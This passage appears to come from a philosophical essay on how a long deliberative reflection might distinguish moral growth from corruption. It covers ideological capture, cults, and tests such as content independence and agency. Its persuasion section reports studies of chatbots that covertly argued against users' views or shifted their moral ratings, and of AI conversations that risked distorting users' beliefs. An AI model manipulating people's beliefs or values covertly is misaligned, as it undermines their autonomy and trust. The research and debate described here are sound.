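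Luck also matters while an idea is rare. An idea that starts with one person in a large population has a little under a 1 in 10 chance of catching on, even with a 5% advantage, because its first few holders may fail to convince anyone. But if a society keeps producing catchy doctrines, some of them will catch on.

### Whom people copy

Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) describes several biases in how people choose what to copy, including a bias towards certain content. In 2001, Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg found that the more disgusting an urban legend was, the more willing people were to pass it on. A description of a slaughterhouse might spread for the same reason, so this bias could help hens.

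People also imitate those with prestige, even in habits that have nothing to do with their success. On the Pacific island of Pohnpei, men gained prestige by bringing huge yams to feasts, and they worked hard to grow yams so heavy that each took several men to carry. In a council, a brilliant mathematician's moral views about fish might spread because others admire her theorems.

Finally, people may conform, meaning they are even more likely to adopt the majority view than if they copied someone at random. Suppose each councillor asks three randomly chosen colleagues and adopts the view that most of them hold. A view with 60% support rises to about 65% after one round and passes 99% after six. A view with 1% support falls to 0.03% after one round.

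Conformity can therefore stop a catchy idea before it spreads. If one councillor in ten conforms in this way and the other nine spread the doctrine about language as before, the doctrine dies out unless about 28% of the council already believe it. Unfortunately, the same barrier would keep out a good idea, such as the view that hens matter when only a few members of a council of egg farmers hold it.

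### Copying or reconstructing

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people rarely copy ideas the way cells copy genes. They hear a few sentences, infer what the speaker meant, and build their own version using what they already believe. For example, someone who copies a wobbly drawing of a five-pointed star will probably draw a neater one, because she recognises what it is supposed to be. Stories and doctrines also tend to change towards versions that people find natural, which Sperber calls attractors.

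Suppose some councillors hold the careful view that hens suffer but don't dread the future, and the rest hold the simpler view that hens don't really suffer. In each round, 5% of those who hold the careful view misremember it as the simple one, and 1% of those who hold the simple view switch to the careful one. The simple view ends up with 5/6 of the council, whatever its initial share, even though nobody preferred to copy it.

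Sperber's objection weakens the comparison with genes, but it doesn't make the council's conclusions more reliable, because a hundred separate councils would settle near 83% whatever the truth about hens. Joseph Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002 that selection still matters if there are several attractors, because people may be more likely to adopt one than another. Attraction and selection probably both affect real beliefs.

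### What ideological capture is

An idea that spreads for bad reasons does limited harm if people later notice what is wrong with it. In ideological capture they stop noticing, because the belief system controls how they judge evidence against it. Three features tend to produce this:

- **Doubt counts as a fault.** A believer who finds a problem with the doctrine concludes that she is weak or disloyal, and tries to correct herself instead of the doctrine.
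- **Believers distrust critics in advance.** They learn why critics are ignorant or wicked before they hear what the critics have to say.
- **Leaving is costly.** Someone who changes her mind may lose her friends, her work or her home.

If someone distrusts critics, criticism can even strengthen her belief. Suppose a councillor's teachers have told her that enemies of the truth will attack the doctrine about language. She thinks an attack is 90% likely if the doctrine is true and 60% likely if it is false. Each attack then multiplies her odds that it is true by 1.5, and three attacks take her from 50% to 77%. She calculates this correctly from the probabilities her teachers chose.

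Sensible people also distrust some critics in advance. Few doctors would change their minds about smoking because a tobacco company disagreed. But an outsider can check the doctors' reasons for distrust, such as the industry's record of hiding its own research, whereas a captured group's main evidence that its critics are dishonest is that they disagree with it.

### Lysenko and Soviet biology

Soviet biology had all three features. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their surroundings. His supporters dismissed geneticists as servants of bourgeois ideology. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Several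 geneticists renounced their views before the meeting ended, and many others lost their jobs.

Many Soviet biologists never believed Lysenko. About 300 scientists signed a letter against his influence in 1955, and some physicists sheltered genetics research in their institutes. Genetics recovered soon after Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, lost power in 1964.

The case is a reason to distinguish captured institutions from captured people. The academy could no longer correct its mistake, but many biologists knew about it and hid their views. They were able to rebuild genetics because the ban ended within a working lifetime, before their doubts could die out as the council's doubts about fishing did.

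### Groups devoted to careful reasoning

An interest in good reasoning does not seem to prevent capture. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people with links to troubled groups in the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. Brennan belongs to this community and considers most of it healthy.

One of the groups was Leverage Research, whose members wanted a complete theory of psychology. They spent many hours at a time examining the hidden causes of one another's beliefs. Some began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another, and over time many came to believe that the occult could really influence people. Leverage gave its researchers work and often housing, meals and therapy. Most of their friends and partners were also members, so leaving was hard. Former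 members told Brennan that there was no single wrongdoer, which suggests that a group can become ideologically captured without any one person causing it.

Another group, Black Lotus, was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader taught that all choices had hidden selfish motives, and applied this to any outsider whom others respected. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader consulted several others. Even if three of them thought he was wrong, he could send the fourth to talk to the objector, who would hear only from someone who agreed with the leader.

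Leverage doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because its members revised their beliefs. When they noticed that their first theory of the mind was incomplete, they looked for others. But teams kept their research secret even from each other, so the healthier teams couldn't warn the others that they were going wrong. Frequent changes of mind are therefore poor evidence that a group can correct itself.

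Scholars often treat the beliefs of such groups as a leader's excuse for control. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, and said the beliefs themselves did much of the damage. Brennan thinks this is also true of the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths, who held a version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened. At least one person accused of a killing seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading her blog. Brennan admits that this account is speculative, because the Zizians have no former members to interview.

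Groups did better when they had goals they could visibly fail at. At Leverage, people working on a cryptocurrency stayed closer to normal than those who spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation, tested its techniques on outside volunteers and dropped those that didn't seem to help.

This should worry the council, because it would spend centuries on abstract questions with no obvious way to fail. Brennan advises trusting long, abstract chains of reasoning less, especially if they conclude that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. By that standard, the council that reasoned its way from hen farms to ending life on Earth should have stopped to check its argument. However, these interviews can't show how common capture is, and one interviewee suspected that rationalist groups go wrong in more interesting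 ways than other groups, but no more often.

### Would a religion or a science count?

Religions differ too much for a single answer about whether they are cases of ideological capture. Some teach that doubt is a sin, warn their members about critics and shun people who leave. These religions meet the definition if their members can no longer take objections seriously. Others encourage arguments about doctrine and make it easy to leave. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in 2023 and 2024, 35% no longer had the religion they grew up with, so whatever they had learned about doubt hadn't stopped them changing their minds.

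Scientific communities have milder versions of the same features. Physicists ignore most letters about perpetual motion machines, and a biologist who rejected evolution would struggle to find a job. Scientists can also be wrong for a long time. Most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's 1912 proposal that continents move, and only evidence from studies of the sea floor persuaded them to accept it in the 1960s. But the people who supplied that evidence became famous instead of losing their careers.

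A council that deliberates about morality has no physical evidence to check its conclusions against. If it agreed for a thousand years that hens don't matter, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had stopped listening to objections or had heard no good ones. They could learn more from how the council treats a member who raises a new objection. If she gets a careful answer and keeps her seat, the council is probably not ideologically captured, though it may still be wrong.

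### Where human values might break down

Wei Dai suspects that people's values are fragile even when no group is trying to capture them. In 2018 he compared them to machine-learning systems that classify images, which can label ordinary photographs correctly but fail on unusual ones. Researchers can also fool these systems with adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways too small for a person to see. Dai thinks human values probably make sense only in a small range of situations and often lead to bad behaviour outside it. He suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults might be cases where people exploited such weaknesses in human values.

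Unfamiliar situations could cause trouble even without an adversary. Dai imagines someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem able to feel. She has to decide whether she may switch it off, and her instincts developed without experience of such choices. Leaving the game running could also be a mistake, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

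A reader asked how someone's values could be wrong about what she values. Dai replied that if a person's reactions become more or less random in strange situations, it seems mistaken to treat them as her real values. A subjectivist who appeals to idealised values can accept this answer, which implies that some reflection would lead people into situations where their reactions are no longer evidence of what they value.

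The AI researcher Rohin Shah thought the comparison was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick judgments to fail in unfamiliar environments, but people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't know enough to judge well. Explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they classify correctly.

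Dai answered that explicit reasoning has its own adversarial examples, namely arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but they sometimes fail together, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He thought these checks might often protect people from manipulation by other humans, but not from something much better than humans at finding weaknesses.

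Paul Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, and that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values. But he doubted that the comparison with classifiers added much, since the remedies would be quite different. He also argued that people who reflect in good conditions could choose which experiences to have. Dai accepted that such people could put off strange experiences until they were ready for them.

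However, people who choose their experiences to protect their values can miss good reasons to change them. Shah mentioned the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. A councillor who avoided everything that might upset her values would never have learned what he did. Dai pointed out that people who are certain of their values can tell their AI systems to block any message that might change those values, while people who think they still have something to learn have to stay open to persuasion. As a result, the values people have thought about least might be the best protected from change.

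### Epistemic black holes

In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the extreme possibility that merely thinking about some ideas could make a person very likely to adopt them. If such an idea also discouraged further change, people who adopted it might never give it up. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these ideas "epistemic black holes". They have factual beliefs in mind, but a moral doctrine could trap people in the same way.

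An idea doesn't need to be very attractive to capture most of a council. Suppose one in a thousand councillors outside a belief system joins it in each round, and nobody leaves. Half the council has joined after about 690 rounds, and 99% after about 4,600. But if one in a hundred members leaves each round, the share who belong never rises above about 9%. To judge the danger, we need to know how many people leave such belief systems as well as how many join.

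### How easily people are captured

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is trustworthy, and respond to good reasons. He thinks propaganda mostly fails unless it tells people what they already want to hear. Even when people accept a wild rumour, they often don't act on it. Many Americans believed a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. One man went there with a rifle, but hardly any of the others did more than complain online.

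His case is stronger for practical beliefs than for abstract goals, which, as Hanson argued, people can't test. And if people compare new claims with their existing beliefs, they will resist unfamiliar good ideas as well as bad ones.

The sociologist Eileen Barker collected some of the best evidence on recruitment to an intense religious group. In the 1970s many people thought the Unification Church (whose members outsiders called Moonies) brainwashed its recruits. According to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, her surveys in 1978 and 1979 covered 224 British members and 217 people who attended the Church's workshops. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that 90% of those who attended a workshop did not join, and that most of those who joined left within two years. In its review of her book, The Spectator (1984) put the share still full-time members two years later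 at 4%. Barker concluded that mind control could hardly explain why people belonged.

Critics of such groups reply that 4% is a lot for a two-day workshop. Only about 1% of those who attended Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward to commit themselves, and they went home to their ordinary lives. A small risk could also add up over a long reflection. If a person met 50 such movements and had an independent 4% chance of staying in each, she would have only a 13% chance of staying in none. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who resists one movement is likely to resist others, and members continue to leave after two years.

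Barker also found little support for the idea that recruits were unusually weak people. Psychological tests showed few such differences between them and the general population. Former members' accounts also need to be read with care. Relatives sometimes paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap members and hold them until they renounced the group, and those members later described the group much more harshly than people who had left on their own.

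Low recruitment rates don't rule out terrible results for those who stay. Over 900 members of the People's Temple died at Jonestown in 1978, many by taking cyanide, some perhaps unwillingly. Anti-cult campaigners had not mentioned the group in their literature before then, so people who watch for capture can miss the worst case.

### Persuasion by AI

The recruiters in Barker's studies were human, but AI systems are now more persuasive than humans in some conditions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and humans argued for political positions in written conversations lasting about 14 minutes. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported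 it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When it was limited to messages of human length at human speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

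This fits only part of Mercier's account. People do seem to respond to evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when the AI had no explicit aim to persuade as when it did, as long as it could use facts and counterarguments. But people can't check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A council could, and it would have good reason to insist on a slower pace. Checking facts would help less with an argument about which things are valuable in themselves.

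Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether people are more vulnerable to persuasion they don't notice. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these changes were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

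The open chatbot probably persuaded people more than the covert one because it could spend a whole conversation on the subject, while the covert one had to wait for the subject to arise. The difference doesn't mean that secrecy weakens persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew that a chatbot was meant to change their minds and they could read its instructions.

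Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments with open persuasion overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people to have such conversations. That is reassuring about ordinary voters, but members of a long reflection would seek these conversations out, so the larger figure from those experiments may be more relevant to them.

The effect of covert persuasion over decades is also unclear. If each eight-week period added 0.034 standard deviations and nothing faded, the total would be about 0.2 after a year and more than 2 after ten years. If the changes faded as quickly as those Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the total would never exceed about 0.11. To make a lasting change, a persuader would have to give people some reason to keep the new belief, such as friends who shared it.

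There is little sign so far that AI has changed opinion on a large scale. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the effects found in persuasion experiments have not appeared outside the lab, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the technology. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes inventing new ideologies and religions, which is closer to ideological capture than slightly shifting someone's view on a policy.

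True ideas might still have an advantage when people pass them on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, those who had heard the case against the theory wrote much more accurate ones, while those who had heard the case for it hardly changed what they wrote. If this difference were common outside the experiment, it would put false ideas at a disadvantage each time people passed ideas on.

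Later corrections also reversed the increase in conspiracy beliefs. The AI had misled these participants, but they could still respond to evidence, so they had not been captured. Few ethics committees would approve a test for capture, because researchers would have to give people friends who shared the new belief and a reason to distrust whoever corrected it.

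## Telling growth from corruption by how the change came about

It is easy to agree that a person's views have improved when a correction removes a false belief about a conspiracy. Changes in values are harder to judge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a genuine change in values, unlike learning a fact, does not make a person's preferences more informed or rational. People therefore need some other standard to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

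Comparing someone's preferences before and after a change isn't enough to tell growth from corruption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see them now, but once converted he would always want to. This looks like manipulation, yet Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look welcome. For example, a child may hate piano lessons at first and later be glad of them.

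A council reflects to find out which values are better, so it can't assume the answer when judging whether its values have improved. Several philosophers have therefore proposed tests of how the values changed, which people could use without already knowing which values are right.

### Four cases

These tests are easier to compare on the same examples:

- A novel turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic.
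- A machine gives its users intense bliss, and they come to think that bliss matters more than anything else.
- A widower with no religion visits a church, where the members cook for him and keep him company. A year later he believes in God and cares most about serving him.
- A slaveholder hears people who escaped from slavery describe what their owners did to them. He decides that slavery is wrong and frees the people he holds.

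The novel and the machine are Carlsmith's examples, though he credits the second to the researcher Carl Shulman. In both cases the person would approve of the change afterwards, and Carlsmith wonders whether it would distort her values or show her something she had been missing. The novel has a mild real-life counterpart in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which found that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards values with a personal focus.

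Nearly everyone now thinks the slaveholder's values improved, so a test that classed his change as corruption would be hard to accept. People disagree much more about the other three.

### Content independence

Carlsmith suggests trusting a change in values less if the method of persuasion that produced it would have worked whatever the message. A hypnotist who can make a councillor care about hens could just as easily make her despise them, so her new concern reflects only what the hypnotist wanted.

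For a moral realist, a method that persuades people equally well of true and false claims provides no evidence about the truth. Suppose a speaker persuades 60% of councils whether her claim is true or false. A council's agreement then doesn't change the odds that she is right. If she persuades 60% when she is right and only 20% when she is wrong, a council's agreement triples those odds.

Carlsmith notes that subjectivists can't give this reason, because they think there is no independent truth for the method to miss. They could say instead that a method that works for any message doesn't use what the person already cares about, so the new value comes from whoever chose the message.

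Love of one's home town is a counterexample. Someone who loves Leeds would probably have loved Lyon if she had grown up there, but few people would call her love of Leeds a corruption. One reply is that she doesn't expect anyone else to share it. The council's verdict on hens, by contrast, will govern whole planets. If the councillors would have reached the opposite verdict after an equally pleasant childhood among people who despised hens, they have a reason to re-examine their own.

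The result can also depend on whether one describes the method as argument in general, which can persuade people of almost anything, or as a particular argument, which supports only its own conclusion. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below.

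On average, the lenient arguments lowered ratings from 7.5 to 7.1 and the strict ones raised them from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither change had faded two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of this movement could have happened anyway, because extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled this out.

Two honest lawyers who each made a good case for one side could push people either way, so that ability alone isn't a good reason to suspect a chatbot. A fairer test would keep the listener and the speaker's skill the same, and measure how much harder it is to persuade the listener of the opposite view.

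The novel passes the test, because nobody could replace its egoism with another doctrine without changing the rest of the book. This is only weakly reassuring, since Carlsmith points out that some ideas might take over people's minds because of their content. The bliss machine probably fails, because intense reward could make people prize almost anything that came with it, although the same may be true of ordinary pleasures. The widower's change is suspect too, because he might have joined any group that treated him as kindly. The slaveholder passes if he responded to what the witnesses reported and would not have been moved by equally eloquent speeches for slavery.

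### Non-resistance

Nobody creates her own values from nothing, so a reasonable test has to allow for outside influences. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposes that a value is a person's own if she would not object to the way she acquired it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions, which in simpler words are:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
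2. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Minimal rationality means that her beliefs don't obviously contradict one another and her preferences fit together. For example, if she would rather save a hen than a crab, and a crab than a mosquito, she would also rather save the hen than the mosquito.

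Christman looks at a person's history because her present state of mind may not reveal manipulation. Brainwashers could give someone a coherent set of desires, and she might continue to develop her life in the direction they chose.

His test resembles the working definition of corruption and seems to share its weakness, because a thorough change can also remove the wish to object. If a surgeon made a councillor indifferent both to hens and to surgeons making such changes, all in one operation, she wouldn't mind when she learned what had happened.

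Christman noticed this problem in a similar account by the philosopher Robert Young, pointing out that severe enough conditioning could make someone identify with her desires even after she learned their source. Christman's own conditions exclude changes that people accept only because something has impaired their ability to reflect. But the surgeon may have left the councillor's ability to reflect intact and changed only what she cares about when she reflects. A safer test would be to ask her before the operation.

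That version has its own problem, because people also resist good changes. The slaveholder stood to lose a fortune and may have tried hard to resist changing. Taken literally, Christman's account would imply that the slaveholder's new concern for the people he freed was not fully his own. One could disregard resistance that comes from self-deception, but someone would have to decide which resistance comes from it.

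The altruist probably wouldn't resist while reading the novel, since she would find it convincing, but she would object if she learned beforehand what it would do. A user of the bliss machine may say that reward also taught her to love music and food. This means little during a session, but more if she still says it after a month away. If the widower discovers that the church feeds every bereaved visitor in the hope of converting them, and he still has no objection after thinking it over calmly, his change passes the test.

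Christman accepts that people will object to different things. He says that for any process someone names as destroying autonomy, he can imagine a person who freely wants her choices to form that way. The test suits a subjectivist because it relies on the person's own attitudes. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) examines Christman's later version of the test, which centres on whether the person would feel alienated from the value.

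A person's lack of resistance to a change at the time is weak evidence that the change was growth. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to see how often the AI risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, because someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript.

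### Responsiveness to reasons

A change in values is responsive to reasons if better arguments against it would have prevented it, or would reverse it now. Responsiveness to reasons is a natural way to separate persuasion from conditioning. Someone who accepts an argument about hens should be willing to drop its conclusion when she hears a good reply, while a hypnotised councillor would not be.

Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) describes a doting mother who admires whatever her son does. Her admiration is poor evidence about his conduct because she would have admired him just as much for doing the opposite.

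A change can be responsive to reasons even if it fails the test of content independence. A brilliant debater might persuade an audience of either side of a question, but the audience is still responding to reasons if a good reply would change its mind.

A value that began for bad reasons can also become responsive to good ones. Some writers have speculated that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Kahane points out that even if so, Marx might later have found good reasons that sustained those views. He contrasts this with rationalisation, where the search for reasons is also biased, as it was for the cattle owner who checked only the studies she disliked.

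A council could test the novel by giving half of its readers the best available reply. If 80% of those who read only the novel become egoists, but only 30% of those who also read the reply do, most readers are probably weighing the arguments. If the second figure is also close to 80%, either the novel isn't persuading readers through its arguments or the reply is a poor one.

Someone then has to judge the reply. A realist can say that good moral arguments are those that tend to lead people to the truth, though she may find it hard to identify them. A subjectivist has to use the person's own standards, which may have changed along with the person's values. The altruist who became an egoist no longer counts other people's suffering as a reason, so she could honestly report that she has heard no good objection. It would help to find out which replies would have convinced her before she read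 the book, but this again favours her earlier standards.

Some good values don't change in response to reasons. Few parents would stop loving a child because someone gave them reasons to, and we don't usually think worse of them for it. People can also be too easily moved by arguments, since some arguments are persuasive but wrong.

The bliss machine probably fails this test, because a user who had read every objection would get the same reward and might well end up with the same view. Whether the widower passes depends on what keeps him in the church. If he learned that its founder had invented its scriptures, he might leave, or he might stay for the company. The slaveholder seems to pass, because he had presumably heard the usual defences of slavery from other owners, and proof that the witnesses were lying would probably have made him reconsider.

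### Agency

The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in values by how much control the person had over it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, she argues that people's values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect both kinds. For her, legitimacy depends on how the change happened, not on whether the new value is good.

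She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley keeps getting videos about jazz from a recommendation system and becomes obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, but Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's seems wrong, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

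Ammann suggests that the difference is how much each person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this only as a starting point.

Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard to explain how someone can steer towards a value she doesn't yet have. Callard argues that people can act on a partial grasp of something good. Daniel couldn't yet hear what his friend heard in jazz, but he had an inkling that it was worth hearing.

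One reader objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her test will sometimes rule out good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She would still keep the test because she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

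People can lose control of their values even if nobody restrains them. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which a simple measure replaces a richer value. Students who judge their education by their grades may stop noticing curiosity and wisdom, which grades don't measure. Similarly, a council that measured cruelty by the floor space given to each hen might stop noticing whether the hens were bored. It would be free to revise the measure but would no longer see a reason to.

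Researchers have developed related ideas for AI systems that influence what their users want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes from manipulation and emphasise that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would turn such preferences into limits on an AI, including limits on how far it may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. They think any system that people use regularly will affect what those people want, so they don't propose to ban influence.

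A subjectivist can use the test of agency, because directing the process makes the new values more clearly the person's own. A realist has a less direct reason to care about agency: people who can stop and reconsider are more likely to catch their mistakes.

The novel passes easily, since readers can put it down at any point. This suggests that agency isn't enough to make a change an improvement. The bliss machine passes only if users who plan to take a month off usually do. The widower was free to leave at first, but after a year all his friends may belong to the church, and he could lose as much by leaving as members of a captured group would. The slaveholder passes if he chose to listen to the testimony. If he heard it only because a court made him attend, he had little control over the process, but that doesn't seem to make his change of heart any worse.

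### Debunking

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Kahane sets out the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So her belief is unjustified.

Suppose a councillor decides whether fish feel pain by tossing a coin. The coin may give her the right answer, but she has no good reason to believe it. A process like this casts doubt on a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that good reasons played no part in it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on the theory of relativity.

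Debunking is most powerful where people have run out of arguments and rely on intuition, because nothing else supports the belief. It can also undermine both sides of a dispute. If one councillor believes that hens matter and another believes that they don't, each only because their parents said so, neither belief is justified.

Kahane argues that debunking arguments about values assume that some values are objective, because otherwise there is no independent truth for people to get wrong. The philosopher Sharon Street uses evolution to argue against that assumption in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She points out that creatures who valued their offspring's survival left more descendants than those who didn't, so natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. If selection had no connection with independent moral truths, most human values are probably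 mistaken.

A realist could reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths. Street thinks this is poor science, because it is enough to say that certain values helped creatures survive and reproduce. She argues that antirealists avoid the problem because they hold that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, whatever caused those attitudes.

For realists, debunking arguments may undermine too many beliefs. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have used evolution to cast doubt on the intuition that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley. But evolution also helps to explain why people think pain is bad, and Kahane objects that such arguments, if they work at all, would force a radical revision of nearly everything people value. Katzke's *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* discusses a further objection, from the philosopher Katia Vavova, that such arguments lead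 to scepticism about everything.

*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* offers realists a reply. People may hold their moral beliefs partly because they recognise moral reasons, just as they believe correct theorems partly because they are competent at mathematics. An explanation that mentioned only evolution and upbringing would then be incomplete. On this view, the slaveholder may have recognised a reason when he heard about the suffering he caused, though the argument doesn't establish that he did.

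A subjectivist who appeals to idealised values can debunk some opinions. If a councillor thinks hens don't matter only because she was hungry when the question came up, her opinion has no link to what she would value after careful reflection. But the subjectivist can't say that ideal reflection itself missed the truth, because on this view the result of that reflection determines what is valuable.

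The widower's belief in God is about a matter of fact, so it can be debunked on any view of ethics. Hot meals and good company have no connection with whether God exists, so if they fully explain his belief, it is unjustified. The slaveholder's new view is easier to defend, because it came from honest testimony, which is connected with the facts about slavery. His old view is easier to debunk, because his profits gave him a motive to think slavery was acceptable whether or not it was.

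A realist would ask whether the novel's power to persuade depends at all on egoism being true, since an equally gifted writer might have won readers over to altruism. The bliss machine is harder to judge, because reward may completely explain its users' new view, or they may have learned from experience that bliss is better than they had imagined.

### The tests together

The slaveholder does best overall and the bliss machine does badly, which is some evidence that the tests measure something important. The novel is the hardest case. It could pass the tests of content independence, responsiveness and agency, but an altruist might still have good reason not to read it, because it would make her stop caring about other people. She objects to where the process leads, and a test of the process alone may never capture that objection.

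The tests also require judging what counts as a good argument or an obstacle to reflection, and a council whose values had changed might judge these differently. It could reduce this risk by writing down its standards before it began reflecting. Many of the results below would change if the details of the cases changed.

| Test | Novel | Bliss machine | Widower's conversion | Slaveholder | Does it need moral realism? |
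|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content independence | Passes | Probably fails | Suspect | Passes if the content moved him | No, but the realist's reason for it does |
| Non-resistance | Passes during reading, fails if she knows beforehand | Passes if users still approve after time away | Passes if he accepts how the church recruits | Doubtful if he resisted at the time | No |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Passes if a good reply would work | Probably fails | Depends on what keeps him there | Passes | No, but a subjectivist must use the person's own standards |
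| Agency | Passes | Passes only if users can stay away | Passes at first, less clearly later | Passes if he chose to listen | No |
| Debunking | Suspect | Unclear | Fails if kindness fully explains his belief | Passes if he recognised a real moral reason | Yes for ultimate values, no for facts |

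## Telling growth from corruption by continuity and endorsement

The altruist in the last section objects to the novel because of the person she would become by reading it. To test that objection, we have to compare her values before and after reading it. We could look for continuity, meaning that the new values grew out of the old ones, or for endorsement, meaning that she herself approves of the change, before or after it happens.

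### Newman's seven marks

The best-known list of signs of continuity comes from the theologian John Henry Newman. Protestants accused the Catholic Church of corrupting early Christianity by adding doctrines to it. Newman replied in his *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845) that an addition can be a form of growth, and he proposed seven marks that separate growth from corruption. He explains them in the chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* (available at Newman Reader).

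Newman took his idea of corruption from living things. Corruption, in his sense, is the breakdown of something that was alive, so a stone can crumble but can't become corrupt. He thought a healthy idea, like a healthy animal, remains one thing as it grows.

The marks are easier to judge in a secular example. In 1776, the American Declaration of Independence stated that "all men are created equal", in a country where people held slaves and hardly any women could vote. Later generations applied the sentence to both groups.

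| Mark | What it asks | The widening of "all men are created equal" |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of type | Does the idea still do the same basic job? | It denied that anyone is born to rule others, and it still does |
| Continuity of principles | Do people still reason from the same assumptions? | They still argue that a government needs the consent of the governed |
| Power of assimilation | Can the idea absorb others and remain itself? | It absorbed religious arguments against slavery |
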